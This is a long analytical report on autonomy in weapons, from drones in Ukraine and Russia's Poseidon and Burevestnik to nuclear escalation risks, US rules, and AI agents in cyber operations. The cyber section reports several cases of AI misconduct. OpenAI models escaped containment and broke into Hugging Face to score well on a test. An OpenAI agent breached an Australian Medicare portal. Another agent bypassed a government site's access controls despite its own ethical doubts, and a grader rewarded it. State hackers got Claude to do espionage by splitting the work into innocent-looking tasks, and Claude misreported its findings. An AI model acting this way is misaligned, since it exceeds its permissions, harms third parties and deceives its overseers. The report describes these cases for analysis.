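| Navigation | Finds its way by satellite signals, its own motion sensors or stored pictures of the ground | It arrives at the wrong place |
| Avoiding obstacles | Detects trees, wires or rocks and steers around them | It crashes |
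| Recognising a target | Labels an object as, say, a tank or a bomber | It takes a tractor for a tank |
| Choosing a target | Picks which object to attack | It attacks something nobody wanted to hit |
| Attacking | Steers into the target and sets off the warhead | Nobody can call it off |

In 2021 Hruby and Miller expected that a sophisticated nuclear-armed drone would need AI to avoid obstacles, identify targets and wait in an area for long periods. They found that the technology still had difficulty recognising objects reliably and planning routes without GPS, and they wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was better understood and proven. Conventional drones have since improved at both tasks. But an army can tolerate a high failure rate in a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, so this progress is weak evidence that the technology is good enough for a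 nuclear weapon.

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous according to whether the weapon or a human operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous. A nuclear torpedo would not count as autonomous if a general had picked its target port, even if it crossed an ocean on its own to get there.

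The same drone can also fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone carries out the mission. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". An army could presumably remove this step by changing its orders and some settings, and an enemy watching the drone would not notice.

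### Finishing an attack after the radio link fails

Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and the link is most likely to fail near the target. The drone descends, so hills and buildings block the signal, and it comes within range of any jammer that protects the target. Onboard image recognition lets it finish the attack anyway:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, watching the picture from its camera.
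2. A machine-learning model trained on pictures of vehicles marks likely targets on the screen.
3. The pilot selects one.
4. Software stores what the target looks like and finds it again in each new frame, many times a second.
5. If the target drifts to the left of the picture, the software steers left.
6. The warhead explodes on impact.

Only the first and third steps need the link, so jamming that starts after the pilot has selected a target comes too late. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour that loses contact 500 metres from its target flies the last 18 seconds without human control. Nobody can stop it in that time, and if smoke hides the target, the software may switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

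If an army removed the third step and let the software attack whichever object best matched its training pictures, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. It would need better software to work well, but might not need new hardware. Wreckage is therefore poor evidence of how much a drone did without human input, unless investigators can recover its software and settings.

### What drones in Ukraine do without an operator

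Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Software routinely helps the crew recognise targets and navigate, but it doesn't replace them.

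Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the study, had estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The estimate probably reflects favourable conditions, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies want the software.

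The basic Shahed, a long-range drone, navigates and attacks without a pilot, using coordinates that its crew entered before launch. It doesn't recognise or choose targets, so it is closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile than to a robot that looks for them. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

The Russian V2U comes closest to performing all five functions. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy of this kind, though Russia "has come closest", but later in the same study it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS means a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else,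 including its route, while the Pentagon's definition requires only that the drone choose and attack a target on its own.

The evidence about the V2U is also one-sided, since Ukrainian intelligence is the source that called the drone autonomous. Ukraine can examine the wreckage, but that shows mainly what the drone could do. The public doesn't know how often Russian crews let it choose targets. A similar dispute followed a 2021 United Nations report on the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

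### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. In 2015, Russian television showed a slide about it, under the name Status-6, that listed its purpose as destroying coastal economic targets and contaminating large areas, making them unusable for a long time. President Putin announced the weapon in March 2018.

*Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives the Poseidon torpedo's reported length as 24 metres, its range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese digest of an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, puts the length at about 20 metres and the speed at 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 kilometres per hour). No outsider has verified any of these figures in a full-length voyage.

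Putin said in late October 2025 that a test had succeeded. He said a submarine launched the drone with a booster engine, and the drone's reactor then started for the first time and ran "for a certain period of time". That would be an important step, but it is far less than a voyage of thousands of kilometres, and it would not show whether the drone can navigate an ocean by itself.

The submarine Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, left its shipyard for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026. Nilsen relied on Russian military blogs for this report, because neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had published anything about the voyage. The navy had expected the submarine in 2020. Experts in the Izvestia article now expect delivery within a year or two and the first Poseidons on patrol before 2030. These dates are probably optimistic, given the earlier delay. A second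 submarine, the Orenburg, is under construction.

### Could anyone call Poseidon back?

At its claimed top speed, Poseidon would need three to four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. At 10 knots, which would be much quieter, it would need more than three weeks. A war could end in that time, or a government could discover that it had launched the weapon by mistake.

Sending Poseidon a new order would be difficult because seawater absorbs radio waves. Russia communicates with submerged submarines partly through a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at about 82 hertz, a frequency so low that the signal reaches unusually deep. Even so, the signal loses nearly two-thirds of its strength every 28 metres or so. The fraction left at a depth of *d* metres is roughly

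e^(−d/28)

which is about 3 per cent at 100 metres. At 1,000 metres, Poseidon's claimed maximum depth, it is less than one part in a million billion.

The drone could still receive a recall signal by rising at fixed times, towing an antenna closer to the surface or listening for sound signals. Each method would make the drone somewhat easier to find or slower to respond, and an enemy might learn to imitate the signal. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon uses any of these methods.

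It is also not known what the drone does if an expected signal fails to arrive. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. By then Russia's command posts might no longer exist, so a drone that turned back whenever it lost contact would be of little use. The designers therefore had a strong reason to let it continue without contact, though this is inferred from its role and not documented.

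Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted in the Izvestia article, claims that Poseidon can also wait at a fixed point in the ocean and start when it receives a signal. If he is right, a nuclear weapon could lie for weeks or months with no person near it. People would still decide whether to use it if it started only on an order. A design that started when a regular signal stopped would be fail-deadly, and a broken transmitter might be enough to start it. Nothing in his description suggests this second design, but a foreign government that found a Poseidon on the seabed couldn't rule it out.

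### Burevestnik, and how both differ from a ballistic missile

Burevestnik is a nuclear-armed cruise missile powered by a small reactor, which heats air to produce thrust. In principle it can fly for as long as the reactor and the rest of the missile last. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, told Putin in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is an average of roughly 930 kilometres per hour, about the speed of an airliner. Norway confirmed that Russia had launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, but the figures for distance and duration come only from Russia.

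The programme has a poor safety record. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. US officials later said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed.

Like ballistic missiles, Poseidon and Burevestnik cannot be recalled after launch. But they travel for longer, and their onboard systems have to do more on the way.

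| | Ballistic missile | Burevestnik | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and time | About 10,000 km in half an hour | 14,000 km in 15 hours (Russian claim) | 10,000 km in 3 to 4 days at claimed top speed |
| Steering | Mostly in the first few minutes | Throughout the flight | Throughout the voyage |
| Obstacles | Practically none | Hills, weather and air defences | The seabed, ships and undersea mountains |
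| Recall | None | Possible by radio, but nobody has shown that it exists | Possible near the surface, but nobody has shown that it exists |

A ballistic missile lands before leaders can learn much, but they could learn a great deal during a journey of 15 hours or four days. A bomber crew can turn back if new information leads to a recall order. If the two Russian weapons have no recall link, they are slow like a bomber but, like a ballistic missile, cannot be called back. A working link would make them safer in this respect than a ballistic missile, but an enemy could attack the link.

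Both weapons also have more opportunities to go wrong than a ballistic missile. If a ballistic missile's guidance fails, it lands in the wrong place within half an hour, but a lost Burevestnik could circle for hours with a running reactor and a warhead, perhaps over a country that has nothing to do with the war.

### Does any drone have authority to use a nuclear weapon?

No drone is publicly known to have authority to decide on nuclear use. Public accounts describe Poseidon as a weapon that people launch from a submarine or start with a signal, and Gerasimov's account of Burevestnik concerned a test that people had ordered. Neither case resembles a drone that watches for an attack and starts a nuclear strike by itself, but Russia keeps the software of both weapons secret, so public accounts cannot rule out that capability.

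Some American officers have been openly reluctant to fly nuclear missions without a crew. The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could one day fly without a crew. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted people on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

Once people have launched Poseidon, the question of authority loses much of its meaning, because software determines whether the weapon has reached the right harbour. A ballistic missile's electronics also determine when its warhead explodes, but Poseidon's software would have to get many more things right before that moment.

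### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a missile-warning radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. Days later another drone attacked a station near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, apparently with little effect. The Washington Post reported that the United States had told Ukraine it was concerned about the attacks. An American official said the stations had played no part in the war, but a Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian weapons.

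Both may have been sincere. A long-range radar can detect some ballistic missiles that Ukraine fires, though it is less useful against low-flying drones. Russia would also need the same radar to confirm a satellite warning of a nuclear attack from the south, so its conventional and nuclear defences are directly entangled.

A government planning a nuclear first strike would want to disable its enemy's warning radars beforehand, so an attack on those radars can look like the start of a nuclear war. Russia's published doctrine lists an enemy attack on important state or military sites as a possible reason for nuclear use, if losing those sites would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

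That interpretation was unlikely in May 2024 because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the Armavir radars face away from the Arctic routes that most American land-based missiles would take, and Russia had other radars. The same damage during a direct conflict with NATO would be far more dangerous. Russia would have lost radar coverage in one direction, and its officers might have to judge a satellite alarm without radar data to check it against.

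Autonomous drones could carry out such an attack without anyone intending it. A drone like the Harpy searches for radar transmissions. If its sensors covered a warning radar's frequencies and its search area was too large, it could attack that radar even though no officer had chosen it as a target. Investigators might later establish that the attack was an accident, but the government under attack would have to react within minutes or hours.

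### The June 2025 attack on bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had hidden in wooden cabins on trucks and brought close to the runways. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The operation, called Spiderweb, destroyed several Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and that roughly ten of those were beyond repair.

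Spiderweb appears to have relied less on AI than news reports often suggest. Just Security writes that operators selected the final targets on their screens. The drones' software could correct the flight path after a lost signal, identify and prioritise aircraft, and set off the warhead on impact. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. Fully autonomous drones would not need that many operators, so the autonomy was probably a backup for when the link over the Russian mobile network failed.

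Ukraine's security service said some drones used AI to continue on a planned route after losing their signal. It has not published data showing how many did so or whether any of them hit an aircraft. It also had a reason to exaggerate, since drones are more frightening if jamming can't stop them.

Russia had used these bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so the bombers were an obvious military target. They can also carry nuclear weapons. Destroying bombers on the ground reduces an enemy's ability to retaliate, as a disarming first strike would. Russian commanders couldn't know at first whether more attacks would follow elsewhere. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons or publicly raise its nuclear alert level. It had lost only part of its bomber force, and its missiles and submarines were intact.

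The November 2024 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine added a possible reason for nuclear use: reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off and crossed the border. Read literally, this could cover drone attacks on many nights of the war in Ukraine. Russia evidently doesn't apply it literally, but the wording lets its leaders decide which drone attack meets the condition. It's unclear whether the condition would cover the Spiderweb drones, because they took off inside Russia.

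### Drones over Western nuclear bases

In November 2024 the US Air Force reported small drones over several of its bases in England. One was Lakenheath, where analysts believed the United States was preparing to store nuclear bombs again. A year later Belgium reported drones over Kleine Brogel, where analysts believe the United States stores a small number of nuclear bombs. Dutch troops fired at suspected drones over Volkel air base the same month, and in December French forces responded to reports of drones over the base for France's nuclear missile submarines.

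There is no public proof of who was responsible for any of these incidents, and the Dutch recovered no wreckage. Some sightings in Europe that autumn were probably aircraft or stars, because people look up more often when drones are in the news. The Belgian defence minister, Theo Francken, said that the flights over Kleine Brogel looked like spying. He may be right, but hobbyists or pranksters could also have flown the drones.

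A drone over a nuclear base can photograph guards, count aircraft or record the radio frequencies that security forces use. This information would be useful to a spy in peacetime and to someone planning to destroy the aircraft before they could take off. If similar flights appeared at several bases during a crisis, officers might well take them for a rehearsal for an attack. After Spiderweb, they would also have to consider that the drones themselves could be the attack. Commanders could respond by moving the aircraft or bringing nuclear weapons out of storage, which the other side might interpret as preparation for a strike.

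### Searching for mobile missiles and submarines

Russia, China and North Korea put some of their nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot target them in advance. An attacker has to find a truck and then keep track of it. If a satellite photographs a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres per hour, and the next picture comes half an hour later, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. With a picture every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. A drone circling overhead with a working camera reduces the area to almost nothing.

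Image recognition helps because people couldn't look through all those pictures in time. But a drone over the interior of Russia or China would have to survive the air defences, and it might follow a decoy. Tunnels and bad weather also protect the missiles. North Korea is smaller and has weaker air defences, so its missiles are probably more exposed.

Submarines are harder to find. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a small underwater drone searched at ten kilometres per hour and could detect a submarine two kilometres away on either side. It would cover 960 square kilometres a day, so 1,000 such drones would need just over a day to search a patrol area of a million square kilometres. During that time, the submarine could move into water they had already searched. The assumed detection range is probably generous for a quiet submarine, and a drone that did find one would still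 have to report it to the surface.

A submarine is easier to follow when its position is already known, for example as it leaves port. The US military's research agency, DARPA, built an uncrewed ship called Sea Hunter to trail quiet diesel submarines for long periods with little human supervision. It began sea trials in 2016. A government that relies on its missile submarines staying hidden would probably worry that such ships could trail missile submarines too.

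Tracking submarines is perhaps the activity most likely to be misread, because an observer can't tell whether its purpose is peaceful or hostile. A navy may follow every submarine it finds to protect its own ships, but it would also have to find and follow missile submarines before a disarming strike. A country that thinks its retaliatory forces are no longer hidden may disperse more of them or keep them ready to fire sooner.

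### How far base defences act without a person

A typical defence against drones starts with radar, radio receivers and cameras. Software combines their signals, distinguishes drones from birds and tracks each drone. A weapon then jams the drone's link, feeds it a false position, or destroys it with a gun, missile or second drone. Machines routinely handle everything up to the choice of weapon. Whether they may also fire depends on the system, the country and the orders in force, and governments rarely publish those orders for nuclear bases.

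The technology for automatic fire is old. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, which contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003. The case against automatic fire is stronger on a base in peacetime, because police helicopters and small private aircraft may be flying nearby and rounds that miss will fall to the ground.

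In a large attack, one officer may be unable to approve every shot in time. Suppose a radar detects 30 small drones two kilometres away, flying together at 20 metres per second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only 20 of them, so ten will reach the aircraft. The base could add officers, let one approval cover a whole group, or allow the weapon to fire until someone stops it.

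Jamming is the easiest defence to automate, because an operator can switch it off and a mistake rarely kills anyone. At a nuclear base, however, a badly tuned jammer might interfere with the base's own communications. The larger problem is that jamming does little against a drone that does not need a radio link. As image recognition lets more drones operate without one, defenders will have to rely more on guns and interceptors, whose effects are irreversible, and will face pressure to automate those weapons too.

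US law lets the military disrupt or destroy drones that threaten certain domestic sites, including those with a role in nuclear deterrence. Recent US reforms have mainly aimed at speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported on one such order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in October. The next month, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Buying a weapon faster may leave less time to test how well it distinguishes a drone from a light aircraft, and it doesn't settle whether the weapon may fire without human approval.

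### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In its summary, the department highlights the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has no fixed definition of "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

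The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies, and the Pentagon can waive these reviews in an urgent case. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the reviews, and that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

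One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases with people on them against sudden or very large attacks, if the systems target objects and not people. Another covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against objects. A base commander could therefore have an automatic defence against drones without a senior review, as long as an operator could stop it from shooting. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive also doesn't apply to mines, unarmed drones or cyber operations. It therefore doesn't cover a drone that only searches for mobile missiles, even though the search might alarm the other side.

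Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason for it, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

President Trump ordered a further revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rule.

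The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drone warfare should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. The memo concerns conventional forces, but using more drones in more places makes it more likely that one will come near another country's nuclear weapons.

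The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would tighten the rules on autonomous weapons by requiring that operators be able to supervise them and intervene or end an attack (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A drone like Poseidon could hardly comply while too deep to receive a signal. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

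The Senate draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A ballistic missile's detonation follows from the decision to launch it, but the word "detonation" could matter more for a drone that travelled for days and then had to work out whether it had reached its target. Lawyers would have to settle whether the drone's software was making a decision at that point or only carrying one out. The draft doesn't ban AI from choosing the targets of nuclear weapons, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill a week earlier.

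## Cyber attack and cyber defence: which steps run without a person

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to cyber operations, although software has acted without human input in this field for almost forty years. In November 1988 an American student released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Within a day it had slowed or stopped thousands of machines, and he had no way to call it back. AI agents can now examine an unfamiliar network and adapt their plan to it, which his program could not do.

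### The stages of an operation

An attacker looks for targets and their weaknesses, breaks into one computer, spreads to others, and then causes an effect, such as copying data or shutting down equipment. A defender monitors the network and sorts alerts by urgency (triage). If an intrusion is real, the defender contains it by cutting off the affected accounts or machines, then repairs the damage and fixes the flaw that let the attacker in.

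| Stage | What ordinary software does alone | What AI agents now do | What people usually still approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: finding targets | Scans many computers for known flaws | Study each target and look for new flaws | The choice of target |
| Attack: gaining entry | Uses a known flaw | Prepare and test a break-in for one particular target | The break-in itself |
| Attack: spreading | Copies itself wherever it can | Map the network and choose where to go next | Entry to sensitive systems |
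| Attack: causing an effect | Carries out a fixed action | Sort stolen data by value | What to take or damage |
| Defence: monitoring | Records activity and flags known threats | Search the network for intruders | Where the agents may search |
| Defence: triage | Ranks alerts by fixed rules | Investigate and summarise alerts | Whether the threat is real and how to respond |
| Defence: containment | Blocks known malicious files | Recommend action, or isolate a single machine | Cutting off anything important |
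| Defence: repair | Installs updates and restores copies | Find flaws and write repairs | Installing a new repair on a live system |

The last column describes common practice, which the technology does not enforce. Even without AI, a program can go through all the attack stages after its release with no person involved. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The plant's control equipment had no internet connection, so nobody could steer the program once it was inside. Its developers had written rules in advance for which equipment to damage, and it left most of the other computers it infected unharmed.

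NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, had no such narrow rule. Its operators released it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Both Stuxnet and NotPetya could act without a person's approval, but Stuxnet could do far less on its own.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

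In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

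The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so Claude was never given the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data.

People chose the targets, then approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to spread further, and decided what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in and its aftermath, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

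The operators can't have checked much of the AI's work, though by the usual definition they were in the loop at every important step. They were approving the AI's own summary of what it had done. At its peak the AI carried out several operations per second, and even one per second adds up to 3,600 in an hour.

In its summaries, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

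The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is imprecise because Anthropic doesn't say what unit it used to measure the work. If it measured working time, the midpoints of the two examples would put the human share at only 4 or 5 per cent. The overall estimate probably also counts the work of choosing targets and setting up the campaign.

Anthropic had records of what Claude did, so it is a good source for how the work was divided. Its evidence about who was responsible is harder to judge, because it published no technical details that would let outsiders check it. The company also sells the kind of AI that it recommends to defenders in the report. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the percentages, though none of this makes the main finding doubtful.

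### Cases since then

Other state-backed hackers have taken up AI. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that attackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in their operations. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), she cites a Google finding from February that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. This finding does not show that Gemini carried out any stage on its own, because it could also describe a hacker who asks a chatbot for help with each step.

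The most autonomous cyber attack on record came from a company's test of its own models, not from an enemy. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the models escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them do well on the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, identifies the same two models.

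People picked the victims in the Chinese campaign, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concludes that models are becoming more capable of complex, multi-step operations, particularly without their usual safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That forecast now looks too cautious about the models' abilities, although attackers may still choose not to let them run such attacks alone before then.

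### The agent that broke into an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI's researchers had given the agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent turned to the portal after trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

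The agent retrieved public and non-public files. It also changed another organisation's server by creating a small test file there, which it then read back. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said there was no evidence of access to personal information, but investigations were continuing when he spoke.

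| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

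Nobody had told the agent to break into anything. It had a goal and internet access, and the portal's defences were weak enough for it to get past. The researchers had approved the task but not the individual steps. OpenAI kept records, so somebody could in principle have noticed and intervened. But a person is on the loop only if they are watching at the time, and the company found the breach almost eight weeks later, in a review of billions of agent runs.

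The breach was one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and came to light months later. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent's written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it continued. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct.

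The grading may be part of the cause. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues that when automated graders fail to detect cheating, they reward it, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. He was writing about the Hugging Face breach, and Forlini quotes him as saying only that there is "reason to believe" this happened. If he is right, a military agent trained by the same method could have the same problem. A grader that checks only whether the agent found an intruder would not detect how the agent got access to the machine.

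OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Blocking internet access would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, but it would not help an armed force whose agents must move around a live network. However, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence about how often a finished product would do the same.

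### What American cyber forces allow agents to do

Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations, received dedicated money for AI for the first time in 2026. It requested $5 million, according to Enterprise Security Tech, or about 0.4 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.3 billion budget for cyber research. The AI programme includes a pilot in the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that defends the country against foreign hackers.

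The budget line is a poor guide to how much AI the command uses, because the command can also adopt commercial tools and draw on other programmes. General Joshua Rudd, the command's leader, told the Senate in April 2026 that it had a growing number of AI pilot projects and that many were already affecting operations. His *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) lists detecting threats, exploiting weaknesses and directing forces among the uses of AI, but doesn't specify how much any of the tools does without a person.

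Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, was more specific about the limit in an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," he said. His promise does not rule out tools that act unless a person stops them, and the command is testing several levels of oversight. He also spoke of training a model "to go hack an entire country" while sparing hospitals and schools. People could not approve each step of an operation that large, so protecting hospitals would depend mostly on the model's training and on tests beforehand. Novotny said existing military rules cover these risks.

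The US Army has given the clearest public account of AI agents in cyber defence. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) describes Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians that Army Cyber Command set up in April. The group builds agents for particular jobs, such as analysing a suspicious computer or playing the attacker in an exercise. The command now has 17 mission elements that use agents and search the Pentagon's global network every day. The number of agents and people in each element is not public.

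Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said its staff meet daily to decide which risks a person must answer for and which an AI agent could. For now, he said, "humans are all responsible for risk", and no agent may accept any. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), an account of the same conference, adds that the command trains every agent for a defined work role.

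Eubank's rule is easy to apply when an agent proposes an action, such as disconnecting a server, but harder when the agent takes no action. An agent that examines a computer, finds it clean and moves on has in effect accepted the risk that it missed an intruder. Agents search the network every day, so people can't recheck every clean result, though they could recheck a random sample. Eubank didn't say whether they do.

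The Army's other tools leave more of the work to people. Its main platform for defensive data, Gabriel Nimbus, collects more records than analysts can read. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two additions to the platform: NimbusAI, which searches the records for threats, and GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers ask about the data in ordinary language and turns the results into briefings. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, says that soldiers now start with a threat the software has already identified and decide how to respond. Missile warning divides the work in the same way, with the machine raising the alert and an officer judging it.

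The article, which Army Cyber Command published itself, contains no error rates. An earlier Army article, *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), describes a prototype called Panoptic Junction, which works out where a system is most vulnerable and directs monitoring tools there. It reports that the prototype detected malicious activity 87 per cent of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the prototype also flagged harmless activity.

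Roman also reported in July 2025 that the Army planned to have "semi-autonomous digital agents" by 2033. Within about a year, agents were searching the network daily. The Army may have met its goal seven years early, or it may have meant agents more independent than the ones it has now.

### The pressure to remove the approvals

An Army wargame with executives from 14 technology firms, set in a Pacific conflict, led officials to consider giving AI agents more freedom in wartime. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that they may write a "risk continuum" policy, under which human involvement would vary with the situation. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) adds that the Army planned to begin fielding and testing "two potential units" of agent-based tools after an exercise with industry.

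The appeal of such a policy follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a response to an intrusion takes 100 minutes by hand, of which 15 go on decisions that people want to keep. Software that does everything else 100 times faster cuts the remaining 85 minutes to less than one, so the whole response takes

15 + 85 / 100 ≈ 16 minutes

This is about six times faster than before, and human decisions take up nearly all the remaining time. Making the software another ten times faster would save less than a minute, while automating the decisions instead would cut the total to one minute. As the software improves, people look more like the cause of the delay, even if they take no longer than they used to.

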